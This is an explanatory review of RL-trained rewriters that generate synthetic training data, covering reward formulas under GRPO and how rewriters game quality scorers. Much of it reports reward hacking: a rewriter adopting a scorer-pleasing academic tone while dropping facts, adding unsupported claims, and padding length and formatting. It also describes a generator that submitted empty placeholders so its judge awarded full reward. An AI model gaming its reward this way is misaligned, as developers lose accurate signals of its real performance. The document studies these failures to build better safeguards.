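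Other developers get good results without a scorer guiding the rewriting. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts and models for rewriting web pages by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on half rewrites and half original pages, then averaging their scores over 12 tests. Unmodified DCLM data gave 13.8. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, but turning them into mathematical word problems with solutions gave 15.3, and into tables with a question, 14.8. Using a 27-billion-parameter model for the word problems instead of a one-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 14.8.

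With a prompted model of 1.7 billion parameters, Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 hours. They estimate that ReWire's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 hours. These results suggest that RePro uses less compute than ReWire mainly because its rewriter is small.

Their best prompts also raise a problem for RePro's reward, because they change a page's format completely and RePro's structure test penalises that. SynPro's second rewriter avoids the conflict because its faithfulness test ignores format. Yu and Xiong compared RePro with one format-changing prompt, which asks for varied questions and answers. That prompt scored 20.8 against RePro's 21.7, even with a 30-billion-parameter model writing the questions and answers. No one seems to have compared RePro with the word problems or tables.

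A scorer that reads one text at a time can miss repetition across a dataset. Niklaus and colleagues also compared word problems written by Qwen3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen3 output in a sample of 1,000 had the required problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. The SmolLM2 data still trained better models. They attribute this to variety, since 115 of the Qwen3 texts opened with identical wording, while no opening appeared more than three times in SmolLM2's. A reward that rates each text separately would probably have favoured Qwen3.

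### Training the writer of the rubric

Reinforcement learning can also train the model that writes the instructions instead of the model that writes the texts. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPTIMSYN* for fine-tuning data, the much smaller sets of questions and answers that developers use after pretraining. People usually write the rubrics for such data, which list the criteria a good question and answer should meet. Fan and colleagues argue that rubrics written for one field often fail in another, and that people can't easily tell which criterion helped.

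In their system, Qwen3-8B reads a document, such as a chapter of a history book, and writes five different rubrics for it. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, follows each rubric to write a question and answer about the document. The reward goes to the rubric writer:

- If the question and answer pass simple checks on format, triviality and safety, the reward is their estimated data influence on a chosen model, measured on a validation set.
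- If they fail, the reward is −0.1.

GRPO then compares the five rubrics for each document. The reward contains no learned quality score and no test of faithfulness to the document.

Since the large model needs no training, a developer can use one whose parameters are secret. Fan and colleagues got similar improvements when GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text. However, the reward is noisier, because a good rubric may happen to produce a bad question. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* instead applies the influence reward directly to the model that writes the text.

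Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting history and social science data raised its accuracy on the history questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 22.8% to 57.0%. The best existing dataset in the comparison gave 52.8%. The reward's validation set consisted of other history questions from the same benchmark, which may account for some of the lead. The problem is worse in medicine, where the validation set was the test portion of MedQA, a medical exam on which Fan and colleagues also report results. The model scored 58.8% on it, level with one trained on the existing Medical-o1 dataset. On MMLU-Pro's health questions, which the reward did not use, it scored 57.0%, below the Medical-o1 model's 60.5%.

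## Should the reward be the gain over the source or the score itself?

RePro rewards its rewriter with the score gap, DataMan(rewrite) − DataMan(source), whereas SynPro uses the absolute score, DataMan(rewrite). Under GRPO, which both systems use, the two formulas train the rewriter in exactly the same way, even though the gap seems fairer because turning a bad page into a decent one takes more work than copying a good page.

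### The source's score cancels out

In GRPO, a version's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. Let sᵢ be the score of version i and s₀ the score of the source. Every version has the same source, so the gaps are sᵢ − s₀ and their mean is mean(s) − s₀. Subtracting the mean removes the source's score:

(sᵢ − s₀) − (mean(s) − s₀) = sᵢ − mean(s).

Taking the same number from every reward leaves the standard deviation unchanged too, so the advantages are identical.

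Suppose a page scores 2 and its four versions score 3, 4, 4 and 5. The versions' scores have a mean of 4. Their gains over the original page are 1, 2, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2. Either way, the differences from the mean are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Dividing these by the standard deviation, about 0.71, gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

The other parts of RePro's reward don't change this. Multiplying the quality term by three also triples the source's score, which still cancels, and the faithfulness tests give the same results with either formula. Deleting "− DataMan(source)" from RePro's reward would have left every update the same, apart from rounding errors. Any other bonus that depends only on the source, such as extra reward for difficult subjects, would also cancel.

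SynPro's appendix lists GRPO with eight versions per input, as in RePro. The paper doesn't give its advantage formula, but standard GRPO compares outputs for the same input, so the cancellation should apply there too. The remaining differences between the two rewards are their weights, SynPro's all-or-nothing faithfulness test and its influence term.

### When versions of different pages compete

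The formulas give different advantages if training compares versions of different pages with one another. Suppose a second page scores 4 and its versions score 4, 4, 5 and 5. The table gives the advantages when GRPO treats each page separately and when it pools all eight versions.

| Source's score | Version's score | Gap | Separate pages, either reward | Pooled, absolute score | Pooled, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
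| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.89 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 4 (two versions) | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 4 (two versions) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −1.29 |
| 4 | 5 (two versions) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.13 | −0.26 |

Rewarding the absolute score favours the second page, whose versions average 4.5 against 4 for the first, while rewarding the gap over the source favours the first page, where the average gap is 2 against 0.5. When the gaps from both pages are pooled, even the second page's best versions get a negative advantage, although they cannot score above 5 on DataMan's scale.

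Pooling mainly affects how noisy the updates are, not their average direction, because the rewriter doesn't determine which page it receives. Adding the same bonus to every version of a page raises the probability of whichever versions the rewriter happened to produce. But the probabilities of all possible versions add up to one, so training can't make all of them more likely, and over many samples these effects cancel.

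In this example, subtracting the source's score adds noise because it overcorrects. The sources differ by two points, but their rewrites differ by only half a point on average. Something similar could happen with real pages. In a random sample of 1,000, Yu and Xiong found an average DataMan score of 3.28 for the sources and 4.26 for SynPro's rephrased versions. The scale ends at 5, so the rewrites have less room to differ than the sources.

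The difference doesn't average out if a developer keeps only the best outputs and trains the rewriter to imitate them. Of the eight versions in the table, the top three by absolute score are the three that score 5, and two of them come from the page that was already good. The top three by gap all come from the poor page. Repeatedly selecting by absolute score would give the rewriter the least practice on the pages that most need rewriting. Keeping the best version of each page would avoid this, and both formulas would then pick the same versions.

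### Paying only for improvement

A developer could also reward a rewrite only if it beats its source, for example by setting negative gaps to zero. This does change GRPO's advantages, because the source's score now determines which rewrites receive a positive reward.

Suppose a page scores 4 and its versions score 3, 4, 4 and 5. With the ordinary gap as the reward, the advantages are again −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If only improvement is rewarded, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The version that lowered the page's score then gets the same advantage as the two that left it unchanged.

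Such a reward encourages risky rewriting. A method that raises the score by one point half the time and lowers it by one point the other half earns an average reward of 0.5 without changing the average score. A method that raises the score by one point a quarter of the time and never lowers it earns only 0.25.

A fixed reward for any improvement has a different fault. If a page scores 2 and its rewritten versions score 3, 4, 4 and 5, all four get the same reward, so the group provides no signal about which is best. But the rewriter also gets no extra reward for pushing the score higher once it has beaten the source, which removes one incentive to over-optimise.

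### Gains without improvement

The gain over the source can be positive even when the text has not improved. Suppose a score is quality plus scorer error, and both average zero with equal variance. A source that scores −1 then has an expected quality of −0.5, because on average half of its low score is error. If a rewriter paraphrases it without changing its quality, the scorer makes a new, independent error, and the paraphrase has an expected score of −0.5, a gain of 0.5. A source that scored +1 would lose 0.5 on average.

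This is regression to the mean, which also explains why the pupils who do worst on one test tend to do a little better on the next without any extra teaching. Its size depends on how much of the scorer's error is new. If the errors on the source and the paraphrase have a correlation of c, the expected gain in this example is

0.5 × (1 − c).

A scorer that underrates a page because of its slang will probably underrate a paraphrase that keeps the slang. With c = 0.8, the spurious gain is only 0.1.

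When GRPO treats each page separately, this gain also cancels, because all versions of a page share it. It still distorts averages, so a developer who rewrites only low-scoring pages should expect a positive average gap even from a rewriter that does nothing useful.

Comparing a trained rewriter with an untrained one on the same pages avoids the problem. In SynPro's random sample, the untrained model's rephrased versions averaged 4.10. The trained rewriter's versions scored 0.98 above the sources on average, but training contributed only 0.16 of that gain. The rest came from asking a language model to rephrase the page at all. Results were similar for rewriting pages as questions and answers, where training raised the average from 4.04 to 4.19.

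Subtracting the source's score also helps by removing any error that the source and the rewrite share. If a scorer overrates science pages, for instance, both versions of a science page score too high by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. If the shared error has variance b and the independent error in each score has variance f, the absolute score's error has variance b + f and the gap's has variance 2f. The gap therefore measures improvement more accurately than the absolute score measures quality whenever b is greater than f.

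DataMan may well have large errors of the shared kind. When Yu and Xiong used it to filter source pages, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pages scored 25.6 on DCLM's core tasks, barely above the 25.0 for random pages and well below the 28.6 for the fastText filter. Yet DataMan worked well as RePro's reward. This may be because the reward only has to rank versions of the same page, while a filter has to rank pages on different subjects.

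### Learning the gap directly

Before RePro, researchers working on chatbot answers had rewarded gains over a reference text. In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a model called PIT to read a question and an existing answer, called the reference, and write a better answer. PIT's reward is an estimate of how much better the new answer is than the reference.

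Wang and colleagues considered computing the gap by subtracting one ordinary reward-model score from another, as RePro does with DataMan scores. They decided against it because earlier work had found that reward models rank high-scoring answers unreliably, and that a model trained to estimate the gap directly is less noisy. Instead, they trained a model that reads both answers and estimates the gap, using pairs in which people had marked one answer as better.

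Their first version learned to ignore the reference and score only the new answer, so it was no longer estimating a gap. To prevent this, they added cases in which the model compares an answer with itself. The training objective requires

gap(better, worse) > gap(better, better) > gap(worse, better),

where the second answer in each bracket is the reference. A model that ignored the reference would give the first two the same value, so it could not meet the requirement.

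The gap model matched the correct labels on 72.7% of pairs of Reddit summaries, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. On artificial instruction-following tasks, the gap model scored 96.1% and the ordinary model 87.5%. Both scored 65.6% on chatbot conversations. Each test had only 128 examples, so the difference on summaries is five examples.

The cancellation argument also applies to PIT. For a given question and reference, exact subtraction would take the same number off every new answer's reward, so PIT would on average learn the same thing as from absolute scores. The gap model can therefore help only by judging the new answers better. Wang and colleagues report no version of PIT trained on ordinary scores, so their results don't show how much difference the gap model made to PIT's answers.

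Preference training has a different problem, because the model can change both sides of the gap. Direct preference optimization trains a model to widen the difference between the log-probabilities of a better and a worse text, measured relative to the starting model. That difference can grow by 2 because the better text's log-probability rises by 2, or because the better text's falls by 1 while the worse text's falls by 3. In the second case, the model becomes less likely to write the better text than it was before training. RePro's rewriter can't widen its gap this way because it doesn't control the source. If one model wrote both the first draft and the revision, though, rewarding the gap between their scores would encourage bad first drafts.

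Some methods compare two models' losses on the same text instead of comparing two texts' scores. Reducible holdout loss, a criterion for choosing training examples, is the loss of the model being trained minus the loss of a model trained on held-out data. JEST, which chooses whole batches of captioned images, uses a similar difference. The difference is small for gibberish because both models predict it badly, whereas choosing examples by high loss alone would favour it.

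SynPro's influence reward is also a difference of this type. Yu and Xiong train a copy of the stalled model on FLAN, their reference set, and measure how far this lowers its loss on the rewrite. This is a proxy for what they want to know, which is how far training on the rewrite would lower the loss on FLAN. The two are roughly proportional for small training steps, and the proxy needs only one round of training for all the rewrites. Both losses in the difference depend on the rewrite, so the subtracted loss doesn't cancel under GRPO.

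### Which pages should the rewriter practise on?

RePro's rewriter was trained only on pages whose DataMan scores could still rise. PIT's results show that learning from texts with little room for improvement can be hard. Wang and colleagues trained PIT in two rounds, first on answers from existing datasets and then on better answers from a well-trained chatbot. They used a separate reward model to compare PIT's answers with the chatbot's originals on 1,000 conversations.

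| Training | PIT's answer better | PIT's answer worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First round only | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Second round only | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| Both rounds | 46.3% | 32.3% |

Starting with the chatbot's answers taught PIT almost nothing, but the same answers were useful after practice on easier ones.

However, excluding the best pages from training removes a useful signal. If seven versions of a top-rated page keep its score of 5 and one drops to 4, the damaged version has an advantage of −2.65, which strongly pushes the rewriter to leave good pages alone. RePro's rewriter never gets this signal during training, although about a fifth of the pages it later rewrites have the top rating.

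A low score also doesn't mean a page can be improved. A list of random keywords has plenty of room to improve on DataMan's scale, but no faithful rewrite will turn it into a lesson. A developer could instead choose the pages on which an untrained rewriter raises the score most. This measures the chance of improvement more directly, but it favours pages the scorer had underrated.

### Which rewrites should go into the training set?

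The choice between gap and absolute score matters most when a developer selects finished rewrites, because selection doesn't subtract a group mean, which would cancel the source's score. A page whose score rises from 1 to 3 has a larger gap than one that rises from 4 to 5, but its rewrite is still the worse text, and the language model is trained on the rewrites, not the originals.

In one of Yu and Xiong's examples, the rewrite of a page about Kate Upton appearing in *Elle* magazine removed image names and an invitation to comment, and the page's fastText score rose from the 16th percentile to the 33rd. Despite this gain, about two thirds of the pool still scored higher. RePro ranks finished rewrites by their absolute fastText score, so a rewrite like this one doesn't get into the training set.

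The source is often the wrong comparison. If the filter would have discarded the source, the rewrite's value depends on whether it is better than the text that would otherwise be included. If the source stays in the training set, the rewrite's value depends on how much it adds to the source. A 400-million-parameter model scored 19.0 when trained on the best source pages, 20.2 on RePro's best rewrites and 21.7 on both together. The rewrites therefore helped more when they were added to the source pages than when they replaced them, which neither a single text's score nor its gain over the source can show.

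Rewriting pages that were already good also helped. When Yu and Xiong kept only rewrites of pages that had failed the fastText filter, the four-billion-parameter rewriter's result fell from 21.7 to 21.1, retaining 77% of its gain over source pages. The rest of the gain depended on rewrites of pages that had passed. Selecting rewrites by how much they improve on the source's score would tend to remove these, since their sources already scored well.

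Yu and Xiong did not compare the two rewards in RePro or SynPro, and there seems to be no published controlled comparison for training data. Comparing the two systems' results would not isolate the effect of the reward, because the systems also differ in their source pages, reward weights and training schedules. Testing the two formulas under GRPO with separate pages would only measure chance differences between runs. A more useful experiment would select rewrites from one pool twice, once by gain over the source and once by absolute score, and train a model on each selection.

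### Small differences with large effects

With either reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a difference of a hundredth of a point, which may be pure noise, affect the rewriter as strongly as a full point. For example, versions that score 4.01, 4.02, 4.02 and 4.03 get exactly the same advantages as versions that score 3, 4, 4 and 5.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that this leads to gaming in image generation. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, using eight images per prompt. With UnifiedReward as the scorer, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed after about 160 training steps. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered, so its faster collapse fits the explanation, although two scorers are not much evidence.

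To solve this, they compared every pair of images in a group and rewarded each image with its win rate, the share of the other images it beat. A separate model judged the pairs. To find out whether any improvement came from the new judge or the new reward, they also trained a model on win rates computed from UnifiedReward's own scores. The table gives results on two tests of how well images match their descriptions.

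| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Switching to win rates while keeping the same scorer greatly reduced the darkening in the sample pictures, and Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key to stable training. But the switch accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench, and the other 5.1 came with the new judge.

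Win rates also don't remove the problem that Wang and colleagues describe. Images scoring 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 and 4.04 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just like images scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4, and GRPO then divides the win rates by their standard deviation. But win rates do reduce the effect of an extreme score. If four images score 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 5.0, the best has an advantage of 1.73 with raw scores and 1.34 with win rates. A trick that scores far above everything else in its group therefore gets less reinforcement, which may be why the darkening decreased.

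DataMan's ratings are whole numbers, so they can't differ by a hundredth of a point, but a one-point difference can still have a large effect. If seven versions of a page score 4 and one scores 5, the higher-scoring version has an advantage of 2.65. DataMan and GPT-4 gave different overall ratings to nearly a fifth of test documents, so the extra point may well be a mistake. SynPro's influence reward can take fractional values, so if all eight versions tie on quality and faithfulness, the advantages depend entirely on differences in influence, however small.

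Counting small differences as ties would address this more directly. Wang and colleagues did so when they evaluated PIT with a reward model, treating two answers as tied if their scores differed by less than about 0.2. A rewriter's reward could use the same rule, as long as no version received an advantage when all the versions in its group tied.

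## How do rewriters game a quality scorer?

When Yu and Xiong tried the DCLM fastText classifier as the quality reward for RePro's rewriter, the reward quickly rose to a high value and levelled off. They found that the rewriter had taken on an academic tone that the classifier scores highly. The one rewrite they publish from this experiment leaves out most of the source page's facts. RePro itself rewards the rewriter with DataMan ratings and uses the fastText classifier only to filter source pages and finished rewrites.

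They call this hacking, and the example supports them, but it is only one page. They don't state whether this run kept RePro's faithfulness rewards. They also report no language model trained on these rewrites, so we don't know how much the new tone would harm training data. A high reward alone doesn't show whether quality improved. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) measured both reward and benchmark results for models trained to write counselling responses and fiction. When a reward model's score was the only reward, that score kept rising while the models' results on separate benchmarks began to fall.

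### The better filter made the worse reward

As a filter, fastText is much better than DataMan. Yu and Xiong trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on each selection from their pool of 72 billion tokens, and the table shows the models' scores on DCLM's scale.

| Pages selected by | Distinct tokens | Average of 22 tasks | World knowledge | Language understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 7.2 billion | 25.0 | 23.6 | 33.9 |
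| DataMan | 7.2 billion | 25.6 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| fastText | 7.2 billion | 28.6 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| fastText, looser cutoff | 14.4 billion | 27.1 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| fastText and DataMan together | 14.4 billion | 28.1 | 28.6 | 37.2 |

DataMan's selection improved results on knowledge tests by four points but did worse than random pages on language understanding, a category that includes HellaSwag and LAMBADA. DataMan's coarse scale may partly explain this. About a fifth of source pages get the top rating of 5, so a filter that keeps a tenth has to choose among pages with the same rating. But fastText's top fifth still scored 27.1, so coarseness can't explain the whole gap.

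Yu and Xiong conclude that merging the two selections may not increase the supply of good data, because the merged set scored below fastText's top tenth. But at an equal size of 14.4 billion tokens, the merged set beat fastText alone by a point, so DataMan seems to find some useful pages that fastText ranks lower.

A filter can use a crude signal to select existing web pages, such as whether a page contains "because" and "for example". Authors writing for human readers usually use those words when they are explaining something, so the filter works without checking for the explanation itself. A rewriter can add the words without adding an explanation, and the words then no longer reliably indicate one.

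A fastText classifier is easy to game because of how it computes its score. With two classes, each word and word pair in effect has a fixed weight. The classifier averages these weights over the document and converts the average into a probability. The score doesn't measure whether one sentence follows from another or whether a claim is true.

Suppose that explanatory words such as "furthermore" have a weight of 2, names and figures −1, and all other words 0. A 50-word page has ten explanatory words and ten names and figures. If we ignore word pairs, the scores would be as follows.

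| Version of the page | Average weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Names and figures deleted | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Names and figures replaced with explanatory words | 0.8 | 0.69 |

These weights are invented, but any word with a below-average weight lowers the score. The rewriter can therefore raise the score just by deleting facts that contain such words.

Reinforcement learning can also raise such a score in small steps. Almost any change of wording shifts the fastText score a little, so GRPO can nearly always rank the eight versions of a page. DataMan reads the text in order and gives whole-number ratings, so adding one more "furthermore" will usually leave its rating unchanged. This makes DataMan harder to exploit, but not immune. When Yu and Xiong removed the faithfulness rewards, the DataMan score also rose sharply while the rewrites became less faithful to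 their sources.

The academic tone probably comes from the classifier's trusted set. Half of the trusted examples are instructions with answers, and "the text outlines" is a natural way to begin when asked for a summary. The phrase is much rarer on ordinary web pages, so it should have a high likelihood ratio. This does little harm in a filter, because few web pages have this tone, but a rewriter can give it to every page.

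### Five rewrites of a page about Gallipoli

Yu and Xiong show how several rewriters handled one web page, a list of about 50 words giving five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. The list covers Gallipoli's location in Turkey, the 1915 attack by British and colonial forces, the name Dardanelles Campaign, the Allies' withdrawal, and ANZAC Day, when Australia and New Zealand remember their war dead. The remaining item gives five death tolls: 43,000 for Britain, 15,000 for France, 8,700 for Australia, 2,700 for New Zealand and 1,370 for India. An advertising label, a comment widget and the crawler's metadata surround the list.

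| Rewriter | Death tolls | List format | Claims added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, prompted | all five, as "casualties" | kept | none |
| Trained with fastText as quality reward | none | dropped | losses "on both sides" |
| Trained without faithfulness rewards | all five | dropped | geography, war aims and dates, one of them wrong |
| Full RePro | all five, as "casualties" | dropped | "initial advances" |
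| Full RePro after imitating GPT-4o | all five | changed to a numbered list | reasons for the withdrawal |

The fastText-trained rewriter describes the page instead of restating it. Its version begins "The text outlines five significant facts", and later sentences open with "Additionally", "Furthermore" and "Overall". It mentions "a detailed account of the casualties" but leaves out all the figures, as well as the year, the name of the campaign and the identity of the attackers. It also refers to losses on both sides, although the source lists only Allied deaths. The rewrite is about 100 words long, twice the length of the list. A language model trained on it would learn the style of a summary but very little about Gallipoli.

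The rewriter trained without faithfulness rewards, by contrast, produced a short essay of about 280 words. It keeps all five figures and correctly states that these soldiers were killed, but it introduces the figures as "estimates ranging from", as if the five national tolls were competing guesses. It correctly adds that the Allies wanted to relieve pressure on Russia and that they withdrew in January 1916. It also wrongly dates the start of the operation to May 19, 1915, although the naval attack had begun on February 19 and troops had landed on April 25.

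Full RePro's version is much closer to the source. It removes the advertising label and metadata and keeps every figure. Yu and Xiong write that RePro "strictly adheres to the original content and structure", but their example contradicts this in three ways.

First, the trained model replaced "deaths" with "casualties", which normally also covers the wounded, missing and captured. A reader can no longer tell that 43,000 British soldiers died. The untrained model did the same, so training may not have caused this error, but it didn't remove it either.

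The rewrite also removes the bullet points, leaving five separate sentences under a new heading. The instructions for RePro's structure test give almost the same change, a bulleted list turned into plain sentences, as an example of failing to preserve structure. Such a change can still increase RePro's reward, because losing the structure point lowers the reward by 1 and each extra point from DataMan raises it by 3.

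Finally, the trained model wrote that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances". The source mentions no advances, and the rewriter's prompt forbids adding claims. The untrained model added no claims and kept the bullets, so it was more faithful on this page.

RePro's rewrites usually preserve what a page contains. Yu and Xiong extracted the key points of 30,000 pages and checked whether the rewrites supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the points and omitted far fewer than WRAP's or ReWire's did. But because the check starts from the source's points, it can't detect a claim that the rewrite adds, such as the one about initial advances.

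The version of RePro that was first trained to imitate 50,000 GPT-4o rewrites did somewhat better on this page. It made clear that the soldiers had been killed and still presented the facts as a list, numbered rather than bulleted, but it invented reasons for the withdrawal. Yet 400-million-parameter models trained on its data averaged 20.8, compared with 21.7 for ordinary RePro, so a single example is a poor guide to which rewriter produces better training data.

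### Tone

The fastText experiment is the clearest case of a rewriter exploiting tone. The higher FineWeb-Edu scores for Wikipedia-style rewrites suggest that other scorers have a similar weakness. But a new tone may also make a text easier to learn from, so changing it isn't always gaming. Researchers have to train models on the rewrites to tell the difference.

Niklaus and colleagues used prompted rewriters that were not optimized for a scorer. Their source pages already had FineWeb-Edu ratings of 4 or 5, and a model trained on these pages alone averaged 11.8 over 12 tests. The average stayed at 11.8 when textbook-style passages replaced half of the training data. It rose to 13.1 with Wikipedia-style paraphrases and to 14.5 with FAQ lists.

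Rewarding educational style may not produce better training data. The textbook prompt specified clear English, academic subjects and no added details, which a scorer like FineWeb-Edu would probably rate highly, but the rewriting brought no measurable benefit. The Wikipedia style did improve on the source pages, so scoring that style higher is partly justified. But neither style did as well as unmodified DCLM data.

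### Length

Longer text can look more thorough, and RePro's rewriter wrote much longer versions when Yu and Xiong removed the length reward. The reward allows rewrites up to 1.25 times the source's length, but this limit is based on the whole page, including menus and metadata that the rewriter should delete. If these make up half of a 400-token page, the rewriter can delete them, expand the remaining 200 tokens to 500 and still meet the limit.

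A scorer's preference for length can distort a dataset even when no model is being optimized to raise its scores. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) wanted to give a small student model practice at what it did badly. They had the student answer questions and scored its answers with a reward model. A larger model then wrote new training questions based on the 1,000 questions with the lowest-scoring answers. The researchers fine-tuned the student on the new questions and answers, then repeated the process.

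One experiment used the Game of 24, a puzzle that requires combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Choosing questions by low reward produced a worse student than choosing them at random. Kessler and colleagues attribute this to the reward model giving longer responses higher scores. Questions with short correct answers could therefore be selected over questions with long wrong ones.

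They also suggest that the puzzle was too unlike the reward model's training data, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations. The low-reward questions did lead to harder new questions at first, so the scores were of some use. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, choosing questions by low reward worked slightly better than choosing them by the student's uncertainty.

The student received no reward for its answers, so this was biased selection rather than gaming. Using the same scorer to reward a generator would directly encourage longer answers.

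A rewriter can fill space with repetition if the scorer doesn't penalize it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B to write stories with a rubric-based reward raised its score for repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6, where lower is better. Yu and Xiong chose DataMan for RePro partly because earlier work found multi-criteria rubrics to be more robust rewards than single scores, but a rubric can still miss repetition. They checked RePro's rewrites by hand for degenerate text and repeated formatting patterns and found none.

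### Format

If a scorer gives higher scores to tidy formatting, a rewriter can raise its score by reformatting the text. Without the structure reward, RePro's rewriter used Markdown formatting far too often. The structure reward discourages such changes but doesn't prevent them. The full version turned a stew recipe written as one paragraph into five numbered steps, and the recipe's fastText score rose from the 83rd percentile to the 95th. It also removed the list from the Gallipoli page.

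Numbered steps may well improve a recipe. Program code offers a clearer test, because researchers can run a program to see whether it still works after its style has improved. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, rewarded models for code that was clean as well as correct. Their quality scorer is not a learned model but a set of rule-based checks for problems such as unused variables, missing documentation and security flaws. Each problem adds a weight between 0.5 and 10 according to its severity, and the quality score is

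1 / (1 + total weight).

A program with no detected issues scores 1, and one low-severity issue, which has a weight of 1, halves the score. The quality score made up 50% of the reward, passing tests 30% and correct output formatting 20%. The table shows how models trained with and without the quality reward perform on held-out problems.

| Model | Quality without | Quality with | Correctness without | Correctness with |
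| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The code from OLMo, the smallest of the three models, became cleaner but passed fewer tests. The reward favours this trade-off because the rise in quality adds 0.5 × 0.073, or about 0.037, while the fall in correctness subtracts 0.3 × 0.088, or about 0.026. It may also be easier for a weak model to remove an unused variable than to fix an algorithm.

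Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not degrade, which is true of the two larger models, Qwen and Llama, but not of OLMo. Chance may account for some of OLMo's decline, because the whole dataset had only 200 problems. The results for Qwen and Llama show that a quality reward doesn't have to reduce correctness. To check for gaming, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people 159 pairs of programs without revealing which model had written which, and the raters preferred the quality-trained model's code 78.6% of the time. But all of these programs came from Qwen, whose correctness had improved, so the check couldn't reveal a problem with OLMo.

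Consistent formatting can also hide a loss of variety, as it did in Qwen3's word problems. When Niklaus and colleagues extended their check to 10,000 outputs from each model, 7,619 of Qwen3's began with exactly the same label, while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. More rigid formatting correlated with somewhat lower downstream performance (−0.29).

### Added content

A rewriter can also raise its score by adding material that the source doesn't contain. DataMan rates knowledge novelty and semantic density but not truth, so a precise date can make a page look more informative even if it is wrong, as in the Gallipoli essay. Yu and Xiong found that SynPro's rephrased pages also became less like their sources without the faithfulness reward.

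Small additions remain in full RePro's rewrites too. The source page about Kate Upton says she "represents" *Elle* for September 2013. The rewrite calls her "renowned" and puts her on the magazine's cover. The cover detail may be true, but it isn't on the source page.

Some added content is useful. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 31.2 on world knowledge with ReWire, which lets a 70-billion-parameter model fill gaps from memory, and 30.3 with the better of the two RePro rewriters. Yu and Xiong attribute the difference to facts the large model learned in training. A rewriter with one or four billion parameters has fewer reliable facts to add, and a scorer that doesn't check facts rewards incorrect additions as much as correct ones.

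Other additions are useless. *Rubric Curriculum RL* also describes models that began inserting non-English tokens into their stories when trained directly on a self-verification signal, which the judge evidently did not penalize. In one sample, a string of symbols appears where the name of a newspaper should be.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case from training a generator to propose scientific ideas, with a language model as the judge. The judge received the abstract of a real paper and gave a reward of 1 if the proposed idea matched it. The generator learned to submit empty placeholders instead of its reasoning and answer. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, scored it as a match and gave full reward.

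The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1 by the eleventh. Plotted, this would look like a model that had suddenly learned the task. The researchers discovered the trick only by reading outputs that had received full reward, then changed the judge to stop it.

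## What keeps a rewriter from gaming its scorer?

RePro's main defence is its three faithfulness rewards, which encourage the rewriter to keep a source's meaning, structure and length. Yu and Xiong also trained the four-billion-parameter rewriter without them. On a sample of 128 pages, the DataMan reward quickly rose to a high level while all three measures of faithfulness fell sharply. With all four rewards, quality, meaning and structure improved together and the length reward stayed high.

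They then trained 400-million-parameter models on equal amounts of source pages and rewrites. The table gives scores on DCLM's scale.

| Training data | Average of 22 tasks | Commonsense reasoning | Language understanding | World knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source pages alone | 19.0 | 23.6 | 27.1 | 20.1 |
| With rewrites from the untrained rewriter | 19.8 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 20.2 |
| With rewrites trained without faithfulness rewards | 19.5 | 22.4 | 25.6 | 20.4 |
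| With rewrites from full RePro | 21.7 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 21.2 |

Without the faithfulness rewards, reinforcement learning made the rewrites slightly worse as training data than the untrained model's rewrites. Scores rose while downstream performance fell, as in over-optimisation, though one run can't show where the decline began. The fastText filter picked the best rewrites in every case, so the loss occurred despite a second scorer applied after training.

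Yu and Xiong also removed the faithfulness terms one at a time and examined 30,000 rewrites from each version. Without the meaning term, the average BERTScore was 0.56, compared with 0.75 for full RePro and 0.69 for the untrained model. Without the structure term, the rewrites had too much Markdown, and without the length term, they were much longer. The untrained model tended to strip Markdown and write short, summary-like text. These results show that each term controls the feature it measures. They didn't train language models on these rewrites, so we don't know which term contributes most to downstream performance.

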